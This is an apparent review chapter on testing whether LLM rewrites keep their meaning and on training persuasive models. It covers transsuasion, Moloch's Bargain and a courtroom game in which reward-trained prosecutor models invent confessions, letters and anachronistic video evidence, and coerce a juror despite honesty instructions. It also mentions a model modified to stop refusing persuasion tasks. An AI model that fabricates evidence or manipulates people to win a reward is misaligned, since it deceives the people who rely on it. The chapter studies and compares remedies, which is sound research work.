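*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) gives human reviewers a useful rule: two claims differ if some possible evidence would support one but not the other. The rule is hard to apply, however. The same guidelines count "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, even though evidence that a method won nine tests out of ten would support only the second claim.

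The simplest automated test measures the similarity between the embeddings of the source and the rewrite. It is fast and can detect a rewrite that is off topic, but it is poor at catching small changes that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum, while negating the sentence gave a higher score of 0.98.

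Embeddings handle numbers especially poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with an answer mentioning a 20% stake rather than a 5% stake. Thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. MiniLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues used for their essays, did no better than chance. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), most embedding models respond more to how numbers look than to their size.

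BERTScore, a related measure based on the embeddings of individual words, has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues found that it stayed around 82% in every condition, even though the models had changed the certainty of many diagnoses.

A second test uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The rewrite makes the same claim as the source if each entails the other, a stronger claim if only the rewrite entails the source, and a weaker claim if only the source entails the rewrite.

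Programs estimate entailment from examples and combine the results for longer texts. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe one such method, SummaC. If *e*(*i*, *j*) is the estimated chance that source sentence *i* entails rewrite sentence *j*, and the rewrite has *m* sentences, then

score = (1/*m*) × Σ*ⱼ* max*ᵢ* *e*(*i*, *j*).

The program scores each sentence in the rewrite by the best support it finds for it, then averages the scores. Averaging can hide a serious error. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one false sentence scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86.

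Entailment programs also make mistakes, both by missing factual errors and by reacting to harmless rewording. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that these programs failed to flag summaries with a single altered fact, partly because they could not process the whole source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) found that scores changed even when a rewrite kept the meaning, especially when it used a logically equivalent negative, such as "not unsafe" for "safe".

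The third test splits both texts into small claims and checks each one. Two numbers summarise the result:

- precision = share of the rewrite's claims that the source supports
- recall = share of the source's claims that the rewrite keeps

Gharsallah and colleagues compared checking methods by adding more and more errors to correct answers, such as changing the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. Scores from claim-by-claim checking tracked the number of errors better than a model's single overall judgment did.

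For some documents, a program can extract the details and compare them with the original. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, did this for recipes by splitting them into ingredients, quantities and steps. Their score falls sharply if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but stays the same if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. They used such scores to test 19 models on sequences of 20 edits that should have returned each document to its original state. Even three of the strongest models at the time had corrupted about a quarter of the content by the end.

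### Testing changes to one sentence

The following invented sentence contains a condition, a hedge and a number:

> When people use it every night, the lamp probably helps them fall asleep 9 minutes sooner.

The table shows what each test should find if it works properly. The last row is a harmless rewording, which a good test should not flag.

| Change | Embedding similarity | Does the source entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the source? | Claim-by-claim check |
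|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" becomes "19" | Probably misses it | No | No | Catches it |
| "Probably" disappears | Probably misses it | No | Yes | Catches it if the hedge stays with its claim |
| "When people use it every night" disappears | May react to the missing words | No | Yes | Catches it if the condition stays with its claim |
| "Used nightly, the lamp probably gets people to sleep 9 minutes earlier" | May raise a false alarm | Yes | Yes | Passes it |

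The claim-by-claim test depends on splitting the sentence carefully. If a program splits it into "people use the lamp every night" and "the lamp helps them fall asleep 9 minutes sooner", it drops the condition and the hedge before any checking begins.

Checking whether the source entails the rewrite catches all three harmful changes, but catching omissions also requires checking whether the rewrite entails the source. The lamp advertisement that left out the headaches passes the first check because everything in it follows from its source. Suppose the source makes four claims, about the trial's length, its size, the 9 minutes and the headaches. The advertisement's precision is then 3/3 and its recall is 3/4. Recall would also be 3/4 if the advertisement left out only "six-week", so someone still has to decide which omissions would mislead a buyer.

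### When changing a claim is an improvement

A large embedding shift is not in itself an error. An essay that a model completes from its first paragraph must contain new material, and clearer wording can change an embedding without changing a claim. The students' revisions are a useful comparison but not an ideal, because a student who ignored good advice would also have changed little.

Some edits make a text more accurate by changing its meaning. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) gives the example of a record human body weight of "635 g", which should be 635 kg. Correcting the unit fixes an obvious mistake but fails a test of meaning preservation. Neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Kaliutau checked whether the changed claims were true, so their results concern faithfulness to the source rather than accuracy.

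A system should therefore allow some changes of meaning, but it should tell the writer about each one. It could leave "635 g" in place and add a note suggesting the correction, so the writer can check the figure and decide.

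## Marketing text trained on audience response

A company that posts advertisements online can collect thousands of reactions to them, and a language model can learn from those reactions which wording to prefer. Nobody has to decide in advance whether a text should be catchier, warmer or better argued. But the model learns to reproduce whatever accompanied favorable reactions, and that may include false claims.

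In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) use the term "transsuasion" for rewriting a text to get a better response while keeping the sender, audience, time and channel the same. The researchers, who work at Adobe, compare it with translation, which changes the language and keeps the meaning.

### How posts became training pairs

The ideal data would come from experiments that show two versions of a post to similar groups of people. Singh and colleagues instead looked for companies that had happened to post nearly the same message twice. They started with 168 million tweets from company accounts, posted up to January 2023. They dropped replies, very short posts, posts from before 2015 and posts with fewer than four likes, then removed news outlets and accounts that posted unusually often. This left about 3.9 million tweets from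 2,245 accounts.

Two tweets formed a pair if they met three conditions:

- The same account posted them within 45 days of each other.
- A program that compares meanings gave them a similarity above 0.8, or above 0.6 if they also shared much of their wording.
- One ranked at least 40 percentile points above the other in likes.

This produced nearly 1.6 million pairs for eight rewriting tasks. In the simplest task, the model refined or paraphrased a post that had no picture. In others, it added a picture or rewrote the text to suit a given picture.

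In one task, the model could rewrite a post around a different selling point taken from the web page the post linked to. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with two iPhone slogans, "You will lose power before it will", about the battery, and "Hollywood in your pocket", about the camera. These are different claims, so even a successful rewrite in this task does not preserve the post's meaning.

### Training and results

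The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna 1.5, an openly available model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it to predict how many likes a post would get, to write a post that would earn a given number of likes, and to turn the less popular post in a pair into the more popular one. They also trained one version on explanations Vicuna had written of why the more popular post had done better.

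The trained model correctly picked the more-liked of two matched posts 77% to 81% of the time, even for companies or periods that were not in its training data. GPT-4o, given ten examples, was right 60% to 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the pairs contain patterns that a model can learn.

To test the rewriting, Singh and colleagues needed a judge. They trained another copy of Vicuna on all the pairs, including those they had set aside for testing, and called it the Oracle. It compared texts two at a time, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two writers have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that the first one wins is

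P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

| Source of the text | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The more popular post in each pair | 1357 |
| Trained model, after three rounds of rewriting | 1304 |
| GPT-4o | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 1213 |
| The less popular post in each pair | 979 |
| Vicuna before this training | 877 |

By this formula, the trained model should beat GPT-4o about 58% of the time. Before training, Vicuna's rewrites scored lower than the original posts.

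The introduction gives the best human persuader a 64% chance of beating GPT-4o, which is consistent with the ratings. The abstract mistakenly gives 36% as the share of these contests that GPT-4o loses, rather than wins. The "best human" is the more popular post in each pair, which may have been written by an ordinary marketer.

These ratings are weak evidence that the rewrites would earn more likes, because they come from a judge model and not from people who saw the posts. The judge and the winning model started as the same model and were trained on the same kind of posts, so the judge may favor the winner's style. The judge also picked the more popular post only about four times in five, even though its training data included the test pairs.

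Singh and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to opinions. They gave models a person's initial view on an issue and an AI-written argument, and asked them to predict the person's final view. The trained model's predictions correlated 0.47 with the actual final views, compared with 0.07 for Vicuna before training and 0.51 for GPT-4o. A program that simply repeated the initial view would have been a useful comparison. The test also measures only how well a model predicts persuasion, and a model that predicts it well may still write unpersuasive posts.

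### What a like measures

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) printed some of their pairs in the first version of the paper. In one, an account for AMD's graphics products posted the same sentence in May and June 2017, with a different link each time. The first post got 9 likes and the second got 304.

That gap could come from a product launch, a paid promotion or a share by a popular account, but not from the wording. The researchers replaced links with a placeholder before training, so this pair would have taught the model to repeat a sentence unchanged.

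The matching rule makes such cases more likely. The number of likes a post gets varies a lot by chance, so keeping only pairs with a large gap in likes will select for pairs in which one post was lucky.

Other pairs differ in the news they report as well as in their wording. A Greenpeace New Zealand post with the phrase "a win for our oceans" and a hashtag about banning plastic bags got 14 likes. Another, which celebrated a victory in a post about seabed mining and included the word "BOOM!", got 356. Supporters may have cared more about the mining. A model trained on this pair could learn to write "BOOM!" or to mention seabed mining.

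Singh and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. After their filtering, the hour and day of posting explained only 1.3% of the variation in likes, and the difference in likes between paired posts was almost unrelated to the number of days between them. Hashtags, emojis and positive or negative sentiment did not explain the differences either. But none of these checks would detect whether a post got more likes because it offered a promotion or had more interesting news.

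Even a perfectly matched pair of posts would show only which one got more likes. The museum researchers divided clicks by the number of times each advertisement appeared, whereas these researchers ranked posts by likes alone, so a post could score well because more people saw it. Most people who see a company's posts probably follow it already, and many will like a post because they agreed with it before they read it. Liking a post also takes almost no effort. In the petition experiments, the prompts that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got the most signatures, so there is little reason to assume that likes track belief or purchases.

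A developer could avoid some of these problems by scoring the wording directly. Dementaviciute and colleagues' rewriting test used a program trained on people's judgements of which of two texts was more persuasive. Launches and promotions cannot distort a side-by-side comparison. The weakness is that people judge whether a text looks persuasive, which is different from being persuaded.

### Whether the rewrites stayed true

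The training did not reward truth, but Singh and colleagues later tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models did about as well as the one they started from. That is reassuring about their general knowledge, but the questions have little to do with whether a post describes a product correctly.

A second, more relevant test used GPT-4o to judge whether the rewrites matched the facts in the originals. The researchers report a match rate of 88.3% in one place and 94% in another, so either about 12% or 6% of the rewrites changed the facts.

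Some of the published rewrites clearly changed the content of the original posts. A post by AARP, an American organisation for older people, named three popular technology purchases and linked to a report. The rewrite referred to "the top 5 tech trends to watch for 2020", although the number five was not in the original. A post from a Microsoft account recommended using search rankings and web traffic data to improve marketing. The rewrite recommended creating "compelling content" instead.

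### Training on the choices of simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on choices between two texts rather than on likes, and measured how this affected misleading and harmful content. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to give up things they value.

Two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

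The model wrote two versions for each source. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty characters, each of whom chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. The characters came from a collection of short biographies. El and Zou print two of them, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from the choices. The first, rejection fine-tuning, works as follows:

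1. Keep the version that most of the characters chose, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before it.
2. Discard the other version.
3. Train the model to make the kept version more likely.

For one example, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log P(chosen version | source).

This is a simple outcome reward. A version that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins 20 to 0, and the reason it won makes no difference.

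The second method, text feedback, adds the characters' written comments. The model also learns to predict what each of the twenty characters thought of the two versions:

loss = −log P(chosen version | source) − Σ*ᵢ* log P(comment *i* | source, both versions).

A character might write that the choice of colours was appealing but the opening line was dull. El and Zou hoped this detail, which a vote would not provide, would help the model learn which parts of a pitch had worked.

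With either method, the characters chose between the two versions without seeing the source. Suppose one pitch for the sleep lamp said "Asleep in nine minutes flat" and the other gave the trial result in full. No character could have known the first was false, and if it won, it would have become an example for the model to imitate. El and Zou point out that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication, so training on real people might do less harm.

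### What "6.3%" means

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. The table gives the share of contests the trained version won, where 50% means training made no difference.

| Task | Llama, choices only | Llama, choices and comments | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
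| Elections | 54.2% | 54.9% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Social media | 52.8% | 52.4% | 55.4% | 57.5% |

The first of these results is a win rate 6.3 percentage points above 50%, which the abstract describes as a "6.3% increase in sales". Total sales could not rise, because every character had to buy one of the two products. The win rate measures how often one pitch beat another, so a shop that switched to the trained model might see a larger or smaller change in sales, or none.

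The abstract also combines results from different models and methods.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm for the model and method with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, choices only) | 14.0% more deceptive marketing (Llama, choices and comments) | 5.7% more |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, choices and comments) | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism (Qwen, choices only) | 26.2% and 8.5% more |
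| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, choices and comments) | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more harmful encouragement (same) | As in the abstract |

When gains and harms are paired correctly, they still rise together, and disinformation in the election messages looks slightly worse. But the increase in deceptive marketing that accompanied the best sales result was less than half what the abstract implies.

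### How often the texts misled

El and Zou measured harm by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each text three times and averaging the results. The harm figures in the paper's abstract are relative increases, which can look large when the starting rate is low, so the absolute rates are more informative.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Choices only | Choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
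| Misrepresentation in pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Populism in campaign messages | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
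| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about 3 more in every 1,000. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches three times and found deception in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. The increase may not be real, because most of it comes from the single low reading of 1.76%.

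The rise in the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, is much more certain because the three readings barely varied. In Llama's posts, however, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the posts became more popular.

The label "disinformation" here covers any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The test catches that error, but it would also flag a correct number taken from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contains no number. The populism question checks for phrases such as "take back", which concern style more than accuracy.

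Although the question is meant to measure misrepresentation, its wording covers whether a pitch recommends or excuses deceptive conduct, not directly whether the pitch misdescribes the product. GPT-4o evidently applied it more broadly, since El and Zou's main example is a pitch in which the trained model called a watch case silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. People checked 20 texts for each question and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

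El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more contests, but the harms were less consistent. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model with the first audience, but in only 13 with the second. With the second audience, misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison, while unsafe encouragement fell in three out of four.

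The second experiment also shows how much these rates vary by chance. The untrained models were the same in both experiments, yet Llama's rate of disinformation in posts was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second, presumably because it had written new posts. That gap is almost as large as the apparent improvement from training. Qwen's result was more consistent, since its rate with comments rose to 4.79% both times, although this was an increase of 189% from the first starting rate and 77% from the second.

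### Did misleading text win the contests?

El and Zou describe their result as a bargain that trades honesty for success. For the sales task, they also tested that success on people, recruiting 40 participants and keeping the 38 who passed attention checks. Participants compared pitches for 49 products from the untrained Llama and from the version trained on choices and comments, and said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

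The result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.00016), but the test treats all 925 answers as independent. Answers from the same person, or about the same product, tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. Participants also said what they would buy without spending any money.

People therefore seem to like the trained model's pitches somewhat more, but misrepresentation is unlikely to be the main reason, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 pitches would contain any.

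The same reasoning applies to the simulated contests. Even if every extra misleading pitch was certain to win, when it would otherwise have had an even chance, the rise of 0.32 percentage points in misrepresentation would add only 0.16 points to Llama's win rate, out of a gain of 5.9. For Qwen's posts, the extra disinformation could account for at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain. Most of both gains must come from something else, such as livelier writing or vague praise that GPT-4o did not count as misleading. One trained model promised "high-quality materials", which El and Zou describe as a grey area.

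This suggests that a company could discard the misleading texts and keep most of the benefit. Two other results also fit poorly with the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and winning. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, and Llama's posts won more contests without becoming less accurate.

Competition may not have caused the harm. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing can change it in many ways, regardless of which texts the trainer keeps. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on versions picked at random. If such a model also invented more numbers, the characters' preferences would not be the cause.

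None of this makes the method safe. The prompts instructed both models to be faithful, but Qwen still invented numbers in almost three times as many posts. At a rate of 4.79%, about 48,000 of every million posts a company published would contain false figures. Outside safeguards were also inconsistent. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the company's service rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

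The simplest remedy would be to check each winning text against its source before training and discard those that fail. Another option is to subtract a penalty for misconduct from the reward. El and Zou suggest using questions like theirs to detect and suppress bad behaviour during training, but warn that no set of questions will cover everything. A model trained against their test for disinformation could learn to write "dozens" instead of "80", which would pass because it contains no figure.

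### Training on measured changes of opinion

Likes and purchase choices are indirect measures of persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes an attempt to train a model directly on opinion change and measure the result on people. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, altered to stop it refusing persuasive tasks. They trained it in two stages, using data that the AI company Anthropic had collected on how arguments changed readers' views.

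In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the arguments. In the second, it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed a reader's opinion by over two points more than the other. This is the same idea as transsuasion, with opinion change in place of likes. The training method, a form of preference optimization, makes the more persuasive argument in each pair more likely relative to the less persuasive one.

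The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and gave their opinion before and after each one. The models tailored their texts to the reader's profile.

| Text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Altered Llama, before persuasion training | 0.103 |
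| After imitating arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference optimization as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the effect by about 0.3 standard deviations. Preference optimization added almost nothing, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. This does not prove that preference optimization is useless, because the pairs came from the same data as the first stage and may have added little new information. An argument may also have ranked higher in its pair because its reader was more open-minded.

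GPT-4 did no better than neutral text. This is surprising because single messages by GPT-4o had clearly shifted opinions in the British political experiments. The effects also varied widely with the question and readers' initial opinions, so the exact ranking might not hold for other topics.

Singh and colleagues got similar results from preference optimization. After a single round of rewriting, it earned a rating of 1283 on their posts, compared with 1293 for plain imitation, though it kept slightly closer to the facts. If imitation produces most of the improvement, accuracy is easier to protect, because a developer can check every example before training. The British experiments offer some support for this, since imitation made the Llama models more accurate, though no more persuasive.

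## A courtroom game: rewarding belief change and penalising misconduct

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new text throughout training, so a developer can't check every example beforehand and an automatic score has to catch any fabrications. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when that score measures only belief. In their game, one model prosecutes a criminal case and another plays the juror. Training made the prosecutor far more convincing, but also increased the number of facts it invented per game from about one to more than six. The researchers then compared several remedies.

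### How the game works

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had split each trial into short items of evidence, such as one witness's account of an arrest. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these cases for training and 100 for testing.

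The prosecutor was one of two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. It received a summary of the charge and the full list of evidence, and had three turns of about 500 words each to argue for a conviction. After each turn the juror, a larger Qwen model that could not see the list, replied and gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a sceptical one at 0.1. If *b*₀ is the starting belief and *b*₃ the belief after the third turn, then

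reward = *b*₃ − *b*₀ + 0.1 × format score.

The format score checks only the layout of the answer, so this is an outcome reward. The training method runs each case several times and makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

A fixed list makes fabrication measurable. The prosecutor's only legitimate sources are the list and the summary, so a specific fact that appears in neither is a fabrication. Similarly, if a rewriting system has only a source text, any specific fact it adds is a fabrication. In an open debate, a model can cite any fact, so a checker has to find out whether it is true.

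The model that played the juror also counted fabrications, in a separate role as auditor. It counted only claims that introduced a new person, object, document, date or number. Far-fetched conclusions did not count, and distortions of real evidence went into a separate category. These rules probably make the count too low, although a true detail of the original trial would count as a fabrication if the list omitted it.

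### Rational persuasion and manipulation

A prosecutor can behave badly without inventing anything, so Wei and colleagues also had the auditor look for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, rumours and false promises. The other seven are coercive and include threats, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion", which means dictating the verdict or probability of guilt the juror should adopt.

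This list is one attempt to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Playing on someone's emotions can be manipulative even if it involves no false statement and creates no false belief.

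El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. A sound argument for giving a child a nutritious meal does no harm as a process, but the outcome is harmful if the child has an unknown allergy. Manipulation does some harm as a process even when the outcome is good, though other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh that harm. The researchers recommend paying more attention to process, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is underweight.

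El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to hold in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame a client's body in the same conversation. Their list also differs from the one used in the courtroom game. Wei and colleagues accept anchoring (fixing an early reference point in someone's mind), framing, and appeals to fear and guilt, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues include among the mechanisms through which AI persuasion can do harm.

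They also include cherry-picking, which has no entry of its own among the 42 strategies, so a prosecutor is not penalised for leaving out everything that favours the defendant. The game has no defence lawyer to supply what the prosecutor omits, as a real trial would. The misconduct figures that follow do not cover omissions like leaving the headaches out of the lamp advertisement.

### What the outcome reward taught

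After 100 training steps, both prosecutors persuaded the sceptical juror almost completely. Before training, the average shift in belief was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. Afterwards it was 0.86 for both, so the juror typically ended about 96% certain of guilt. When Qwen3-4B trained against this juror, nearly every game contained a fabrication, compared with 73% when it trained against the neutral juror. Misrepresentation and belief coercion also increased sharply, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%.

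Nobody had told the models to lie, and their instructions included "Be honest about what you present." Fabrication also increased in two games the models had not trained on, one where a seller describes a house and one where a nutritionist gives advice.

One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The real evidence was fairly strong, because a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a locked room that one of the men opened. When the trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, presented this evidence, the juror's belief rose to 0.45, but the juror noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the next turn, the model produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub, timed to the minute, although video did not exist at the time of the trial.

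The example suggests why fabrication works in this game. The juror described a gap that the real evidence could not fill but invented evidence could fill exactly. False claims gave no extra advantage in the British political conversations, where a model could usually find another true claim. But a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence soon runs out of true claims, as would a rewriter with one short source text.

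The juror was also unusually easy to fool. Wei and colleagues told it that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". A juror who follows that instruction has to accept the video. The experiment therefore shows what the prosecutor learns from a reward for belief change when the audience cannot detect an invention. Many people reading about an unfamiliar product cannot detect one either.

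A standard result in the theory of persuasion gives another sign that the juror was too trusting. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, build on that theory, in which the listener knows how the speaker chooses what to reveal and updates by Bayes' rule. Across many cases, the listener's final beliefs must then average out to the starting belief:

average of *b*₃ = *b*₀.

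Evidence raises a juror's belief in guilt in some cases and lowers it in others. If that belief starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.96 on average, either far more than one defendant in ten was guilty or, more likely, the juror took a one-sided case at face value. Cheng and You trained small models to persuade a listener played by another model, with a reward based only on the listener's response. They present persuasion as choosing what to reveal without deceiving anyone, but the reward does not enforce this.

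### Honest arguments also earned the reward

The reward did not require misconduct. To find out which strategies went with success, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the sceptical juror. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some prompts and models produce better arguments, so they removed those differences before comparing strategies. If *y* is the juror's final belief, they calculated

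adjusted *y* = *y* − (effect of the prompt and model) − (effect of the case).

They marked each strategy as 1 for games that used it and 0 for the rest, adjusted this marker in the same way, and correlated it with the adjusted shift in belief. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but logical appeals and anchoring were also associated with larger shifts. The reward depended only on belief, however the prosecutor obtained it, so training could favour whichever successful strategy the model found first.

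These are associations, and in some of them the causation may be reversed. The prosecutor knows the juror's belief before each new turn, so a prosecutor that is already winning may be more likely to announce that guilt is over 90% certain. Belief coercion would then be associated with success even if it persuaded nobody.

### Small models and a model juror

Wei and colleagues found much the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model, and the remedies gave similar results when a model from another company, DeepSeek, played the juror. All the prosecutors they trained are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones might behave differently.

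Agreement between two model jurors is also weak evidence about people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so a strategy that works on several models may still fail on human readers.

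Models tended to err by favouring replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new content. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A prosecutor trained to persuade such jurors might learn to sound official, which would fit the invented documents and expert witnesses in some of the published games.

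Cheng and colleagues showed model jurors the same evidence in different orders. The jurors convicted more often when the most damaging items came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade.

Human jurors would presumably reject a surveillance video from the Victorian era. They might still be fooled by a plausible invented letter, since listeners in the contest with elite debaters hardly noticed which claims were false.

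### Did the prosecutor recognise its fabrications?

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model states a claim it can tell is unsupported, and hallucination when it fails to notice that the claim is unsupported. Both mislead the juror, but only deception is dishonest in the sense of saying what the speaker believes is false. The two might need different remedies.

To tell them apart, the researchers collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked the version of the model from each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one test, they gave the model the evidence and asked it directly. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to the turn before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. A model that rejects a claim it presented to the juror as fact looks deceptive,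 whereas one that accepts the claim may never have recognised it as false.

Both kinds of answer occurred. Fabrications from late in training were easier to identify, perhaps because they were more blatant. Yet when the models judged the same set of fabrications before and after training, they accepted more as true afterwards. They also made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models produce some fabrications because they fail to recognise them as false, and that training makes this failure more common.

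The conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. The test contained only fabricated claims, so errors would also rise if the model had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim. The model might also continue the deception when it answers in the role of prosecutor. The safer lesson for developers of rewriting systems is that asking a model whether its own claims are accurate will miss some fabrications.

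### Comparing the remedies

The researchers tried remedies before reinforcement learning, in the reward, and through extra lessons in detecting fabrications. The table shows how each remedy changed the number of different misaligned strategies per game. The rows do not all share a baseline, so small differences between them mean little.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
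| Strategy guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and a penalty | After 200 steps with the penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and a penalty | After 200 steps with the penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% |
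| Practice at detecting fabrications | After 100 steps | Almost none | Almost none |

The guidance defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then invented a letter from the victim's secretary. It dated the letter 1 November 1849 and said it was written a week before the assault, although the assault took place on 3 November.

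For the demonstrations, a model played 200 of the training cases, and the researchers kept only games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. They fine-tuned the prosecutor on 614 such games. This helped at first, but the models quickly returned to misconduct once reinforcement learning with the outcome reward began. Those that had learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved than models without demonstrations. Checking every training example is therefore a good safeguard only if later training does not reward misconduct.

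The penalty changed the reward, and its effect lasted throughout training. Combining it with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations worked best, and persuasion still improved, with belief shifts rising by 31.0% for Qwen3-4B and 48.5% for Qwen3-8B. With the penalty and guidance alone, the gains were 27.3% and 26.0%. Training on belief change alone had raised the shifts by about 76% and 132%, though from different starting points. The penalty therefore made the models considerably less persuasive, but much of the lost persuasiveness had been accompanied by invented evidence.

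In the clothes case, the penalised prosecutor relied on the constable's discovery and the men's false denials, and the juror's belief reached 0.82 after two turns. The prosecutor achieved this strong result without inventing a confession or video. But in those turns it never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she put the bag on her own bed, which could have helped the defence.

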